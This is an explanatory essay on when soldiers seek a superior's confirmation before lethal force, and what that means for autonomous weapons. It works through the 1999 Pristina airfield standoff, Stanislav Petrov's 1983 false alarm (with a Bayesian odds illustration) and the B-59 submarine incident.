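# Seeking a superior's confirmation before lethal action: human judgement and automated systems

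## What seeking confirmation before lethal force means

Seeking confirmation before lethal force means asking someone with higher authority, before an attack, whether it should go ahead. People mostly do this when they see that the attack could have consequences beyond the immediate task, such as a war with a third state, a breach of law or the death of people nobody has yet identified. Military procedures require confirmation in some cases and leave the decision to ask to the individual soldier in others. The practice also matters to the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Critics doubt that these weapons would stop and ask when they should.

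One of those critics, Ray Ramos, led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. His *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) describes a firefight in the Khowst mountains in August 2009 that had already lasted twenty hours. Radio intercepts showed that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

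Ramos still argues that machines must not take such decisions, writing that "AI computes; it does not judge." He grants that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse a sensor. But he thinks close combat on the ground is different. A child crouched by a roadside could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behaviour, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

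His own story is awkward evidence for this. He had judgement, elite troops and a working radio, but he fired wrongly because all his information was consistent and gave him no reason to hesitate. A machine given the same information might well have fired too.

### The claim under test

Arguments like this one rest on the claim that people grasp the wider implications of an attack and can refer the decision to a superior, while a machine pursues its task as specified. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made much of this argument in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He wrote that armed conflict often requires common sense, "appreciation of the larger picture" and some anticipation of where events are heading. Humans might at least possess these qualities, he argued, but robots "definitely do not", a judgement about the robots of 2013. He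 also worried that robots could not tell legal orders from illegal ones, though he conceded that they would not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics measure the machine against an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. A reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), argues that a machine is taking over a role that people had understood to rest on human judgement, and that this change deserves scrutiny whether or not the machine "decides" as a person does. This may be right, but it would be right even if soldiers judged badly, so it leaves open how well they judge.

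In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make a different argument, accepting for the sake of argument that machines could follow the law better than people. They point out that the laws of war permit soldiers to kill legitimate targets but never oblige them to, so a person can decline. They retell George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War of an enemy soldier who ran along a trench parapet holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like it. They argue that an autonomous weapon would apply force to the full extent the law allows.

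That last step is open to question, since a programmer can set limits well short of the legal maximum, just as commanders do for their troops. But nobody can write down in advance an unforeseen reason to hold fire, such as Orwell's when he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran. Orwell didn't ask anyone's permission. A soldier may need permission to attack, but he rarely needs it to hold his fire unless someone has ordered him to shoot.

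### Who may permit an attack

Engagement authority is the power to order or permit an attack on a particular target. A chain of command divides this power by level, which determines whom a soldier has to ask. *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (Huntley, 2022) introduces the system with a scene from the film *Eye in the Sky*. A commander wants to strike two suicide bombers before they leave a house, but a young girl is just outside, and a lawyer tells the commander that the likely harm to civilians means someone more senior must decide. Todd Huntley, a former US Navy lawyer who advised special operations task forces between 2006 and 2016, writes that real life is not so different.

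Before a planned strike, the staff estimate how many civilians it might harm, using intelligence, past data and computer modelling. The estimate is known to leave out people who wander into the area and secondary explosions. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, in a passage quoted by The Cipher Brief, describes lists of sensitive objects that need higher approval, and procedures for referring attacks with a higher risk of incidental harm to more senior commanders, who can evaluate them better. One such procedure is formally called "sensitive target approval and review", a name that appears in a Defense Department letter that Manes (2010) submitted with a court declaration. A general knows about other operations, other intelligence and the government's political aims, which a platoon leader in the field mostly does not.

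The level of command that must confirm a strike is a policy choice and can change. In the campaign against Islamic State, only the head of US Central Command could at first accept the risk in a strike that might kill civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that the coalition later gave that decision to the commander of the task force running the campaign, or his deputy. A lower-level commander can generally answer faster but has a narrower view.

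Rules of engagement are orders that set out when troops may use force, against whom and with whose permission. US and coalition forces use them to restrict force beyond what the law requires, and Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* describes them as part of the guidance that higher command imposes on those conducting attacks. Governments can also relax them. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth has done so, according to *The Ultimate Lawyer Is the Commander*, a Hvylya news report from the time of the 2026 Iran war.

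Self-defence is the major exception. Troops may respond to a hostile act or to demonstrated hostile intent, which means a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent. Huntley explains that the highest-ranking person on the ground may then call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval, often without a formal estimate of civilian harm. The duties to keep harm proportionate and to take feasible precautions remain. The exception exists because troops could be killed while waiting for approval, but it puts civilians at greater risk. *New York Times* reporters alleged that some US strike cells labelled attacks as self-defence to escape the tighter rules. A former officer told the paper that even a car driving miles from friendly forces could sometimes qualify. Huntley replies that, in his experience, striking such a car would require further evidence, such as an intercepted conversation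 or the car's departure from a known bomb factory.

A U.S. soldier can be free to defend his own unit at once but still need authority to defend an ally's troops nearby. The president or the secretary of defense must first grant that authority and pass it down through the rules of engagement.

### Asking for information, asking for permission, refusing

A commander who asks for information before authorising a strike still makes the decision. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, published an account in 2026 of a commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a stated confidence of 0.94 and ninety seconds left to authorise the strike. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, puts a question to the ally's intelligence cell and then authorises the strike. Asking these questions is good practice,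 but it is not seeking confirmation. Like that legal officer, US military lawyers advise commanders but cannot veto their decisions.

A person who asks for permission hands the decision to someone else and holds fire until the answer comes. The same Australian article proposes a similar arrangement, a "second pair of eyes" rule that would require a second authority to agree to certain AI-recommended strikes, with a cap on the delay. Confirmation also includes cases where a soldier already has permission, or even an order, but goes back to a superior because of something the superior may not have known.

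Refusing an order is a much graver step than seeking confirmation. A member of the US forces who wilfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful command can face the death penalty in wartime, under a statute reprinted in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025). Yet troops must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, often called "manifestly unlawful" orders by lawyers, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked sailors. Obedience is no defence if the accused knew that the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. Otherwise, subordinates may presume that an order is lawful and need not check it for doubtful points.

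Countries differ on when a soldier may disobey an order. According to Grimal and Pollard in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, German practice requires orders to be compatible with human dignity and of use for the service, which gives soldiers wider grounds for disobedience than American practice does. Australian law also presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier who receives an ambiguous order must seek clarification, according to Walker-Munro in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*.

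Soldiers have a much narrower legal right to refuse orders than one might expect. A lawful order can still risk a war that nobody intended, but a soldier who sees that risk has no right to disobey. The soldier's remaining option is to ask a superior to confirm the order.

Grimal and Pollard think a machine need not lack this option. They propose that a future military AI should check the orders it receives, even an order to launch nuclear weapons, and reject those that would break the law or that stem from human failings such as revenge. The proposal is theoretical and depends on machines with far greater decision-making ability than those of 2021, when they wrote. But it exposes a gap in the claim under test, because a machine that pursues its task as specified will also query orders if someone specifies that.

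### Why people ask

Soldiers rely partly on ordinary knowledge. They know a good deal about states, families and grudges before they join the military, and they apply it without instruction. For example, nobody has to tell them that hitting a foreign embassy would be a political disaster.

Doubt is another part of seeking confirmation, and organisations can create it deliberately. When Huntley advised on strikes, he asked intelligence analysts for the specific facts that made a person a lawful target. Their answers often confirmed the analysis but sometimes revealed gaps, and a commander who learns of a gap has a reason to wait or ask a superior. Ramos had no one on the ridge to ask such questions.

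Lethal action also weighs on the commander responsible for it. The Australian commander's strike was clean by every measure, but the commander still thought about it for six months. Asking a superior for confirmation shares that burden, which is partly an evasion and partly a sensible check.

People also fear punishment. ScheerPost's *Just Follow Orders or Obey the Law* (2025) reports that, according to US senator Elissa Slotkin, serving troops told her they were worried about their own liability in operations such as the American strikes in the Caribbean. Troops are trained a great deal in obedience and little in legal nuance, yet they can be prosecuted for following a manifestly unlawful order, according to Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They're Aware of Their Duty*. In a poll of 818 active-duty service members, UMass Amherst (2025) found that 80% understood their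 duty to uphold the law even against orders. Whether they would act on it is a "murkier question", the poll's director, Charli Carpenter, says in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. The poll also concerned refusal, and asking for confirmation carries less risk, so more people may be willing to do it. Fear can also discourage asking, if a soldier expects trouble for questioning a superior.

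Machines do not fear a court martial, but it is less clear that only humans can doubt. The 0.94 on the Australian commander's screen was a crude form of doubt, and a designer could make a lower number trigger a question to a superior. How much general knowledge a machine can bring to a decision should be tested case by case.

### Five steps

For confirmation to prevent a wrongful or disastrous attack, five things have to happen in order.

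1. Someone, or something, notices a reason to stop.
2. They ask, instead of keeping the doubt to themselves.
3. The question gets through to a person with the authority to answer, while there is still time.
4. That person gives an informed answer, which requires knowing more than the asker does, or at least looking at the evidence afresh.
5. The asker acts on the answer.

A failure at any step can undo the rest. In Khowst the sequence never began because there was nothing to notice. The commander in *Eye in the Sky* reaches the second step because her lawyer directs her to it. Self-defence rules let troops skip the sequence because the third step will often take too long. The fourth step is easy to overlook, but a superior who gives approval after looking at the same faulty picture adds no information.

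### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate autonomous weapons usually classify them by the human's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Pentagon's own categories roughly match these.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself. Its operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. This restriction is a choice about how to use the drone, so a different user could drop it.

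With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it in time. The Phalanx gun on American warships detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles automatically while the crew watches. Heyns warned in his UN Human Rights Council report that this power to override may be limited, because the machine decides far faster than a supervisor can follow and the supervisor may not see the information behind the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, limits that power further.

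When the human is out of the loop, nobody supervises the individual attack. Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and destroys those it finds. People still decide to launch it, so they stay in what Heyns calls the "wider loop".

These labels don't specify whether anyone seeks confirmation. An operator can approve every attack, and so be fully in the loop, without consulting a superior or having any information that the machine lacks. The labels also describe only the last moments before an attack. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and to define human judgement across the whole engagement. Much of the asking for confirmation has to happen earlier, while a commander is still choosing where and when to send the weapon.

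## Pristina airfield, 1999: an order questioned and referred upward

British officers in Kosovo received orders in June 1999 that they thought could start a battle with Russian troops. NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Serb forces driving ethnic Albanians out of the province, and Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, had just agreed to withdraw those forces. A NATO-led peacekeeping force called KFOR was waiting in Macedonia to move in as they left. Its commander, the British general Mike Jackson, answered to an American admiral, James Ellis. Ellis answered to the American general Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who often dealt with Jackson directly.

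Russia had opposed the bombing but had helped persuade Milosevic to accept terms, and it expected to police a sector of Kosovo on its own. NATO refused, fearing that a Russian sector would split the province into a Serb north and an Albanian south.

### Three days in June

On the morning of Friday 11 June, television pictures showed about 250 Russian troops driving from their peacekeeping posts in Bosnia towards Pristina, Kosovo's capital. They had hastily painted "KFOR" on their vehicles. Clark ordered British and French paratroopers to fly in and take the airfield before the Russians arrived.

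Jackson disliked the plan. KFOR had agreed with the Serbs to cross the border the next day, and the Serbs had prepared the bridges and tunnels on the road for demolition, so the paratroopers could easily have been cut off. *Pristina* (Gareth, 2026), a popular narrative that draws on Jackson's memoir, describes how the plan lost support that afternoon. France withdrew its troops. The Americans offered six attack helicopters but no soldiers on the ground. Jackson threw his rank badge on the table and decided to resign if Clark insisted. He didn't have to, because Clark then announced that Russian President Boris Yeltsin had promised President Clinton that the Russians would withdraw.

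The Russians did not withdraw, and they already held the airfield when KFOR crossed the border at five the next morning. James Blunt, a 25-year-old cavalry captain who later became a singer, was at the head of the NATO column and found about 200 Russians pointing their weapons at his men. By his account, an order to overpower the Russians came over the radio, he and others queried it, and Jackson cut in and told them to encircle the airfield instead. Jackson flew in that evening and shared a flask of whisky with the Russian general, Viktor Zavarzin, in the wrecked terminal.

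Clark still feared that Russia would fly in reinforcements, and Russia had put paratroopers and transport aircraft on standby. He asked Ellis to land helicopters on the runways so that the big Russian transports couldn't use them. Ellis balked, saying that Jackson wouldn't like it, according to a *Newsweek* report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1999). Meanwhile, American diplomats persuaded Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania to close their airspace to Russian military flights.

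Clark flew to Jackson's headquarters, a disused shoe factory near Skopje, on the morning of Sunday 13 June and again ordered him to block the runways. Jackson replied, "Sir, I'm not going to start World War Three for you." They telephoned General Charles Guthrie, the head of the British armed forces, who took Jackson's side. Clark then told Jackson to accept the order or resign. Jackson accepted it, but suggested that British armoured vehicles would block the runways better than American helicopters. Clark agreed, but London refused to let its vehicles be used.

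### How London could stop a NATO order

London could refuse because countries that lend troops to NATO keep some control over them. Fox (1999), in *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps*, explains that a NATO commander in Jackson's position had "operational control" of the national contingents under him. He could give them orders for the mission their governments had approved through NATO's council, but he could not send them on a different one. If he tried, a contingent's commander could consult his government and decline, which officers called playing a red card.

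Governments played the "red card", their right to veto NATO orders to their own troops, at least three times during the move into Kosovo. "The air was thick with them," a member of Jackson's staff told Fox. Clark accepted the principle. He told Fresh Air (2001), an American radio programme, that Jackson's conduct "wasn't technically disobedient" and that the United States insists on the same right for its own troops. He thought Americans noticed the rule less because they usually hold the top command.

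The change from helicopters to armoured vehicles shifted the power to refuse from Washington to London, because the helicopters were American and the vehicles British. According to Clark, Jackson had a subordinate call London. In Gareth's telling, the subordinate, Richard Dannatt, who commanded the armoured brigade, read the order, said "Like hell we will" and rang the Ministry of Defence on his own initiative. Jackson always maintained that he hadn't known Dannatt would call, but Clark never believed him. If Clark was right, Jackson had rearranged the order so that it needed the consent of a government he expected to refuse, which was cleverer than asking for confirmation.

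### What Clark actually ordered

Blunt first told his story publicly in a 2010 radio interview, which the BBC reported in *Singer James Blunt 'prevented World War III'*. He said that Clark gave the command to overpower the Russians and that words "such as 'destroy' came down the radio". He also said that he would have risked a court martial by refusing if Jackson had not stepped in.

Clark's account is milder. He says he wanted helicopters on the airfield overnight so that Russian aircraft couldn't land. In a version of the Skopje argument that King reproduces on a personal website, Clark protests that he is not asking Jackson to start a war, only to block the runways and so avoid a crisis. The order Jackson opposed on the Sunday was also to block runways, though he expected the Russians to fight if pressed.

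These accounts can partly be reconciled because they concern different days. Clark's order of 11 June was to seize the airfield before the Russians arrived. When a command to take it reached a captain on 12 June, the Russians were already there, so it might have sounded much more violent. Blunt said that he had been "party to the conversation" between senior officers, so he may have been listening to them argue.

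Some of Blunt's details are harder to accept. He remembered Jackson refusing, over the radio, to let his soldiers be responsible for starting World War III. But according to Jarvis, who interviewed Jackson about his memoir, Jackson gave his famous reply to Clark a day later, privately in his office. Fox places a similar remark before both, in the teleconference of 11 June. Jackson may have said it more than once, or Blunt may have merged what he heard with what he later read. When Blunt told the story again in LBC's *James Blunt reveals how he prevented World War III* (2020), the order to "overrun and overpower" came from his commanding officer, although that may be the reporter's paraphrase. Gareth adds that Blunt's unit queried the order twice, the first time claiming that part of the message had been garbled. Neither broadcaster's report of Blunt's interviews includes this.

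Adrian Freer, the British paratroop brigadier who negotiated with Zavarzin at the airfield, recalls an extremely tense standoff in Prishtina Insight's *British Brigadier Recalls ‘World War Three’ Moment in Kosovo*. He says it quickly became clear that nobody could talk of evicting the Russians, but he doesn't mention Blunt or an order to attack. There is good evidence that the situation was dangerous, and Blunt very probably did query an alarming instruction. There is much less reason to think that his query changed the outcome. Jackson had been resisting Clark since the day before and would very probably not have let the attack go ahead even if Blunt had kept quiet.

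### What they had to know

Blunt told LBC that the consequences were obviously "far bigger than the entire mission". He and Jackson had to combine several facts to see that, none of which was in the order.

- **Who the Russians were.** They were armed, in the way and aiming at NATO soldiers, which could pass for hostile intent under many rules of engagement. But they were also peacekeepers who had been serving alongside NATO in Bosnia, and their government had just helped to end the war.
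- **What a firefight would mean.** Russia had nuclear weapons, and so did the United States, Britain and France. Freer thought that shooting "could have escalated very easily". A world war was still an unlikely result, but a battle between Russian and NATO troops would have been bad enough without one.
- **That the war had just ended.** Clinton said on 11 June, in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Jim Lehrer of PBS' "NewsHour"* (1999), that the Serbs were leaving in an orderly way and had eleven days to finish. Fighting at the airfield could have wrecked that agreement while Serb troops were still in the province.
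- **That waiting cost little.** The Russians were few, surrounded and short of food and water. After two days, Blunt said, they asked to share NATO's supplies and the airfield.

Jackson knew much more about the situation than Blunt. He spoke Russian, had met Zavarzin and knew by Sunday that the neighbouring countries had closed their airspace. Blunt could see only that the Russians were not about to attack anyone who left them alone. He knew enough to question the order, but probably not enough to judge whether it was right.

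### Clark's reasons

If Russia had landed a few thousand paratroopers at Pristina, it could have taken by force the sector that NATO had refused it, and Kosovo might have been partitioned. Blocking the runway before the aircraft arrived could look like the safer course, since removing several thousand Russians would be far harder than keeping them out. Clark also believed he had the authority to do it. He said that NATO's secretary-general supported him, and in PBS's *Retired General Wesley Clark's "Waging Modern War"* he recalled that Washington had suggested blocking the runways.

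Leaving the Russians in place had drawbacks. Jackson had planned to put his headquarters at the airfield, but The Irish Times' *Jackson tries to put brave face on loss of Kosovo airport* reported that he now needed Zavarzin's agreement for NATO to use it. The Russians stayed until July 2003. However, the reinforcements that Clark feared did not arrive during the standoff, and Kosovo got no separate Russian sector. Closing the airspace dealt with Clark's main worry without a confrontation on the ground. When he repeated his order on Sunday morning, Jackson's staff had already told him about the closure, and his case was much weaker than it had been on Friday.

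### A lawful order that could start a war

Troops must refuse a plainly criminal order, but an order to park vehicles on a runway is not criminal, even if it is rash. Clark reminded Jackson that the order was legal, and Jackson said he understood. An order to "destroy" Russians who had not fired would have been legally much more doubtful, but only Blunt reports that word.

A machine that checked only whether its orders were lawful would therefore have driven onto the runway. Its designers might also have had it compare orders with the terms of the mission, since several officers objected that the operation lay outside the United Nations mandate for KFOR. But that objection only entitled a contingent to consult its government, and did not settle what the government should decide. Guthrie sided with Jackson because of what a clash with the Russians might lead to, which no mandate covered.

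Jackson did not think soldiers should follow their own consciences against the state. He told Jarvis that the armed forces are properly subject to the elected government, and by Jarvis's summary, he thought soldiers should obey or find another job. Jackson defied Clark, but he would probably have had to resign if London had told him to carry out Clark's order.

### Asking when the superior is the danger

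At Pristina the dangerous order came from the top of the military chain, whereas most confirmation procedures assume that the person higher up has a broader view and is more cautious. Blunt's question was useful because someone other than Clark could answer it. If it had gone only to Clark, he would presumably have repeated the order, and the soldiers would have had their confirmation. But Jackson was between Clark and the troops in the chain of command, and the red card gave him and Dannatt a recognised way to reach a government that Clark did not command. An officer in a purely American force could only have tried to go over Clark's head to Washington.

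London and Washington did not give a clear answer. Guthrie told Clark that Hugh Shelton, the most senior American officer, agreed with Jackson. Clark rang Shelton at about three in the morning Washington time, and remembers being told that Shelton and Guthrie did not want a confrontation "but I do support you". Both Clark and Jackson could have cited that reply in their own favour. Shelton later told a Senate committee that he found Jackson's actions "troubling". John Warner, the committee's chairman, complained that an army cannot work with "second-guessing at every level of command".

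Warner had a point. A national veto, or "red card", can stop a good order as easily as a bad one, because governments use it to protect their own interests. Fox notes, though, that the Americans went on to use more red cards in Kosovo than anyone else. On 11 June, Jackson's staff, including its American members, concluded that Washington wanted the airfield taken but not at the risk of American lives.

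The system also came close to allowing the runway operation. On the night of 12 June, while Jackson was away at the airfield, Clark told Jackson's chief of staff to have helicopters block the runway. The American contingent first declined, as it was entitled to, but called back about two hours later and agreed to fly. By then the weather had worsened, so the helicopters stayed on the ground.

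## Stanislav Petrov, 1983: judging a nuclear alarm before reporting it

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, had to judge a warning and tell his superiors whether to believe it. Unlike Jackson and Blunt in Kosovo, he had no order to question, and he could not launch missiles, so strictly speaking he was not seeking confirmation. His case matters because a superior's answer to a request for confirmation depends on what people like Petrov report.

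### The night of 26 September

Petrov, aged 44, was in charge of the night shift at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. He was covering for a sick colleague, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. Soviet leaders feared a surprise American attack at the time, and NATO was preparing an exercise that simulated the use of nuclear weapons.

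Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Within minutes it reported four more missiles and changed the message to "missile strike". Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But they could not see a launch in the satellite pictures, and radar operators told Petrov that they had detected no missiles. He telephoned the command centre above his own, reported a malfunction, and then had to wait. "Twenty-three minutes later I realised that nothing had happened," he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*.

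Sunlight probably caused the alarm. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out that the satellite, the sun and an American missile field in Montana were in line when the siren went off. High clouds could then have reflected enough infrared light to look like a missile's exhaust. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

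The alignment happens near the September equinox, and this was the first since the system formally entered service the previous December. The false alarm is an early example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was built for and those in which it is used. The five reported launches were also weaker evidence than they looked. Different clouds seem to have caught the sun one after another, so a single error could have produced all five reports.

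### Did Petrov report the alarm?

Many accounts say that Petrov did not report the alarm. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that he decided not to alert his superiors, and the Arms Control Association says he later claimed to have refused to pass the alert to Moscow. The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the missiles, but later says that he called headquarters about a malfunction.

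The second version is better supported. An Associated Press interview with Petrov, published in The Times of Israel as *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, also describes him telling his commander that the system was giving false information. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reaches the same conclusion. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), he adds that the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed it. If so, Petrov could not have hidden the alarm.

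The automatic transmission is less certain than the phone call, since Podvig has almost no documents and relies mostly on memoirs and interviews. It does fit Forden and colleagues' observation that Petrov's superiors seem to have been ringing him for more information. The confusion probably arose because Petrov declined to report an attack, and people retelling the story turned this into reporting nothing.

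### What his superiors heard

Petrov's superiors therefore probably received a computer's warning of an attack and an officer's opinion that it was false. Podvig wrote in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that at least three levels of command above Petrov could assess the alarm. If all of them had believed it, Soviet leaders could have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching.

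Other experts thought the danger was greater. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command who knew Petrov, believed that Soviet leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated if told of an attack. Podvig's account is more persuasive because it is based on how the Soviet command system worked. For example, its missiles could not receive a launch order in peacetime. But we can't tell from procedures what frightened leaders would have done, and Podvig says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Petrov's decision made a bad outcome less likely, though it probably didn't save the world.

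Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, although he put the odds at only 50-50. This seems a poor way to inform them, since someone deciding about nuclear war would want to know that the officer on duty gave an attack an even chance. He may have been so definite because he expected them to accept whatever he reported. If he had reported an attack, he told the BBC, "nobody would have said a word against it". An officer who expects this has to make the decision himself, even if the procedure leaves it to his superiors.

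### The odds that it was real

Petrov said he doubted the alarm because he expected an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles and knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. He also found it suspicious that the alarm had passed through 28 or 29 checks so easily. The "highest" rating added to his doubt, because he thought the system should not have been able to reach it in those conditions. In modern terms, the system was poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence did not match how often it was right.

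Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much such knowledge can matter. The odds of an attack after an alarm are the odds beforehand, multiplied by how likely the alarm would be in a real attack and divided by how likely it would be if there were no attack. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements from 1983.

Suppose that the chance of an attack on that particular night was 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that only 1% of real attacks would look like five missiles, and that the system produced a false alarm of this kind on 1 night in 1,000. Then:

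odds of attack = 1/100,000 × (0.01 ÷ 0.001) = 1/10,000

The alarm has made an attack ten times likelier than before, but it is still very unlikely. Now imagine a machine that starts from the same 1 in 100,000 but assumes that any attack would produce exactly this alarm, and that false alarms happen on only 1 night in a million:

odds of attack = 1/100,000 × (1 ÷ 0.000001) = 10

The machine calculates odds of ten to one that an attack is under way. Its arithmetic is as good as Petrov's, and it started with the same estimate of how likely the United States was to attack. Adding his other knowledge one piece at a time shows how much each piece changes the odds.

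| Assumed rate of false alarms | Chance that a real attack looks like this | Odds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 night in 1,000 | 1% | 1 to 10,000 |
| 1 night in 1,000 | 100% | 1 to 100 |
| 1 night in a million | 1% | 1 to 10 |
| 1 night in a million | 100% | 10 to 1 |

With these numbers, knowing what an attack would look like changes the odds a hundredfold, and knowing that the system was unreliable changes them a thousandfold. Either would have been enough to make a false alarm the more likely explanation. Knowing that the system was unreliable mattered more, and this was an engineer's knowledge of his equipment that had little to do with politics or strategy. According to Chatham House, Petrov had spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

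A designer could give a machine both facts, but would have to know them first, and the people who built the satellite system were proud that computers made the assessment. Nine months of service could not have justified a false-alarm rate of 1 night in a million, which is one in about 2,700 years. A more carefully designed machine would have treated its own error rate as uncertain, and an alarm under new lighting conditions as especially doubtful.

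At first, the lack of radar confirmation was only weak evidence of a false alarm. Soviet radars could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact, while the satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning. In the first few minutes, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were on the way. If they still showed nothing a quarter of an hour later, that would have been strong evidence, which was a good reason to wait.

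Petrov's own estimate was far higher than 1 in 10,000. The first calculation gives even odds only if one starts by putting the chance of an attack that night at about one in ten. Perhaps an attack seemed that likely in the autumn of 1983, or perhaps nobody can do this calculation calmly while a siren is sounding. He told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about starting a world war and had to decide "how reliable the information sent by the computer was".

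### B-59: when nobody could reach Moscow

Unlike Petrov, who could telephone his superiors, the officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 could not call theirs when American destroyers found them near Cuba on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. The destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make the submarine surface. The submarine was hot, short of battery power and too deep to receive radio messages, and it carried a nuclear torpedo. Podvig writes that Soviet crews had custody of such weapons at sea, and that the weapons did not yet have devices to block unauthorised use.

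In the well-known version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo. Three officers had to agree, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, refused. Much of this comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals officer aboard, who told the story decades later. A captain from another submarine on the same mission doubted his account. Arkhipov's own account put the dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. People also dispute whether the three officers were allowed to use the torpedo without an order from Moscow.

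If the popular version is roughly right, the officers replaced a superior's answer with agreement among themselves. Arkhipov had no better information than Savitsky and could offer only a second opinion. But a rule that everyone must agree has a great advantage when communications fail, because a single refusal stops the attack. If no answer comes, the crew holds fire by default, which is the safe outcome. The safeguard still depended on luck, since Arkhipov was aboard only because the brigade's staff had to travel on one of its submarines.

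### The cases nobody celebrates

People remember Petrov and Arkhipov because their stories are dramatic and end well. These two cases can't show how often human judgement works, because nobody has a full list of false alarms and what each officer did about them. Even a full list would contain only alarms that somebody or something caught in time, since no false alarm has led to a nuclear war, and it couldn't show how close the others came to causing one.

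Less famous false alarms make the lone officer seem less important. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran a training program on the live computer to impress a visiting party official. The resulting alarm of a missile attack from China reached the General Staff. A higher command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

The United States had a worse scare in 1979. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone in the middle of the night that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling Carter when his military assistant called back to say that other warning systems showed nothing, according to a memoir by Robert Gates that the National Security Archive reproduces. Someone had put exercise tapes into the warning computer. Independent sensors exposed the mistake, but nobody had judged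 the alarm false, as Petrov later did with his, before Brzezinski was called.

Petrov thought that his colleagues would have raised the alarm had they been on shift, because they were professional soldiers trained to obey and he had a civilian education. He may have been right, but he was not a neutral judge. The closest thing to a test of his claim came in the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that all but one recognised the mistake and ignored it. That is a good record for the officers, but one unit's mistake may be enough to cause a nuclear disaster.

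Soviet air defence had also failed badly less than four weeks before Petrov's shift. A fighter pilot following an off-course Korean airliner told ground controllers that it had flashing lights, which a spy plane would have had little reason to show. The controllers ignored this and ordered him to fire. He shot the airliner down, killing all 269 people aboard.

Petrov's treatment afterwards gave other officers little reason to copy him. He received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, and he believed the investigators wanted to blame him to protect the designers of a system that had been rushed into service.

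### Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 to 2026

Keating writes that Petrov is presumably the sort of person people imagine when they call for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It was the first time the two countries had said so, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that China had previously resisted making a public declaration.

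The pledge is a single sentence and includes no way to check that either side keeps it. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems used to warn leaders of an attack. The Soviet Union would have complied with it in 1983, even though a computer misidentified sunlight as missiles, because Soviet leaders kept the launch decision for themselves. American bills would write related limits into law.

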